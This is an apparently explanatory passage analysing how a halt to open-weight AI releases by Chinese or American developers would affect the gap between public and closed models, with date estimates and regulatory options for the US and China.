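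If every developer stopped publishing weights, the existing ones would still work but would fall further behind closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. A year later it would be 458 days behind, or about 15 months, if closed models kept improving. Defenders would have much more time to prepare for new abilities, but no extra time to prepare for those Kimi K3.1 Pro already has, including hacking skills that matched those of Mythos 5 in the British tests. People could also keep fine-tuning the old weights for particular crimes.

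A halt by Chinese companies alone would have a smaller effect, because others now publish capable models. American open-weight models include Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam. In November, the House committees still found that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance. Amazon's Ergo, published in December, was about 175 days behind the best closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches the level that closed models reached around 1 September. If American developers kept to a lag of 175 days, they would publish something as good by:

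1 September 2026 + 175 days = 23 February 2027

On that assumption, a Chinese halt in early December would stall progress in the best public weights for less than three months, until American models surpassed them. The actual pause could be longer, since open releases come months apart and Ergo is only one model. Amazon has advantages that Moonshot lacks, including plenty of chips and a cloud business that can earn money when customers run free models. Microsoft's page for the July letter also lists Amazon as a signatory.

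The United States could require Amazon, Meta and Nvidia to get licenses, and China could regulate its own developers. The two governments could stop most of the world's strong open-weight releases if they agreed to. France's Mistral would come under European rules, and smaller developers elsewhere would need years to build enough compute, unless they could rent it. At the end of 2026, both governments wanted their own companies to keep publishing weights, partly because each feared that the world would otherwise build on the other's models.
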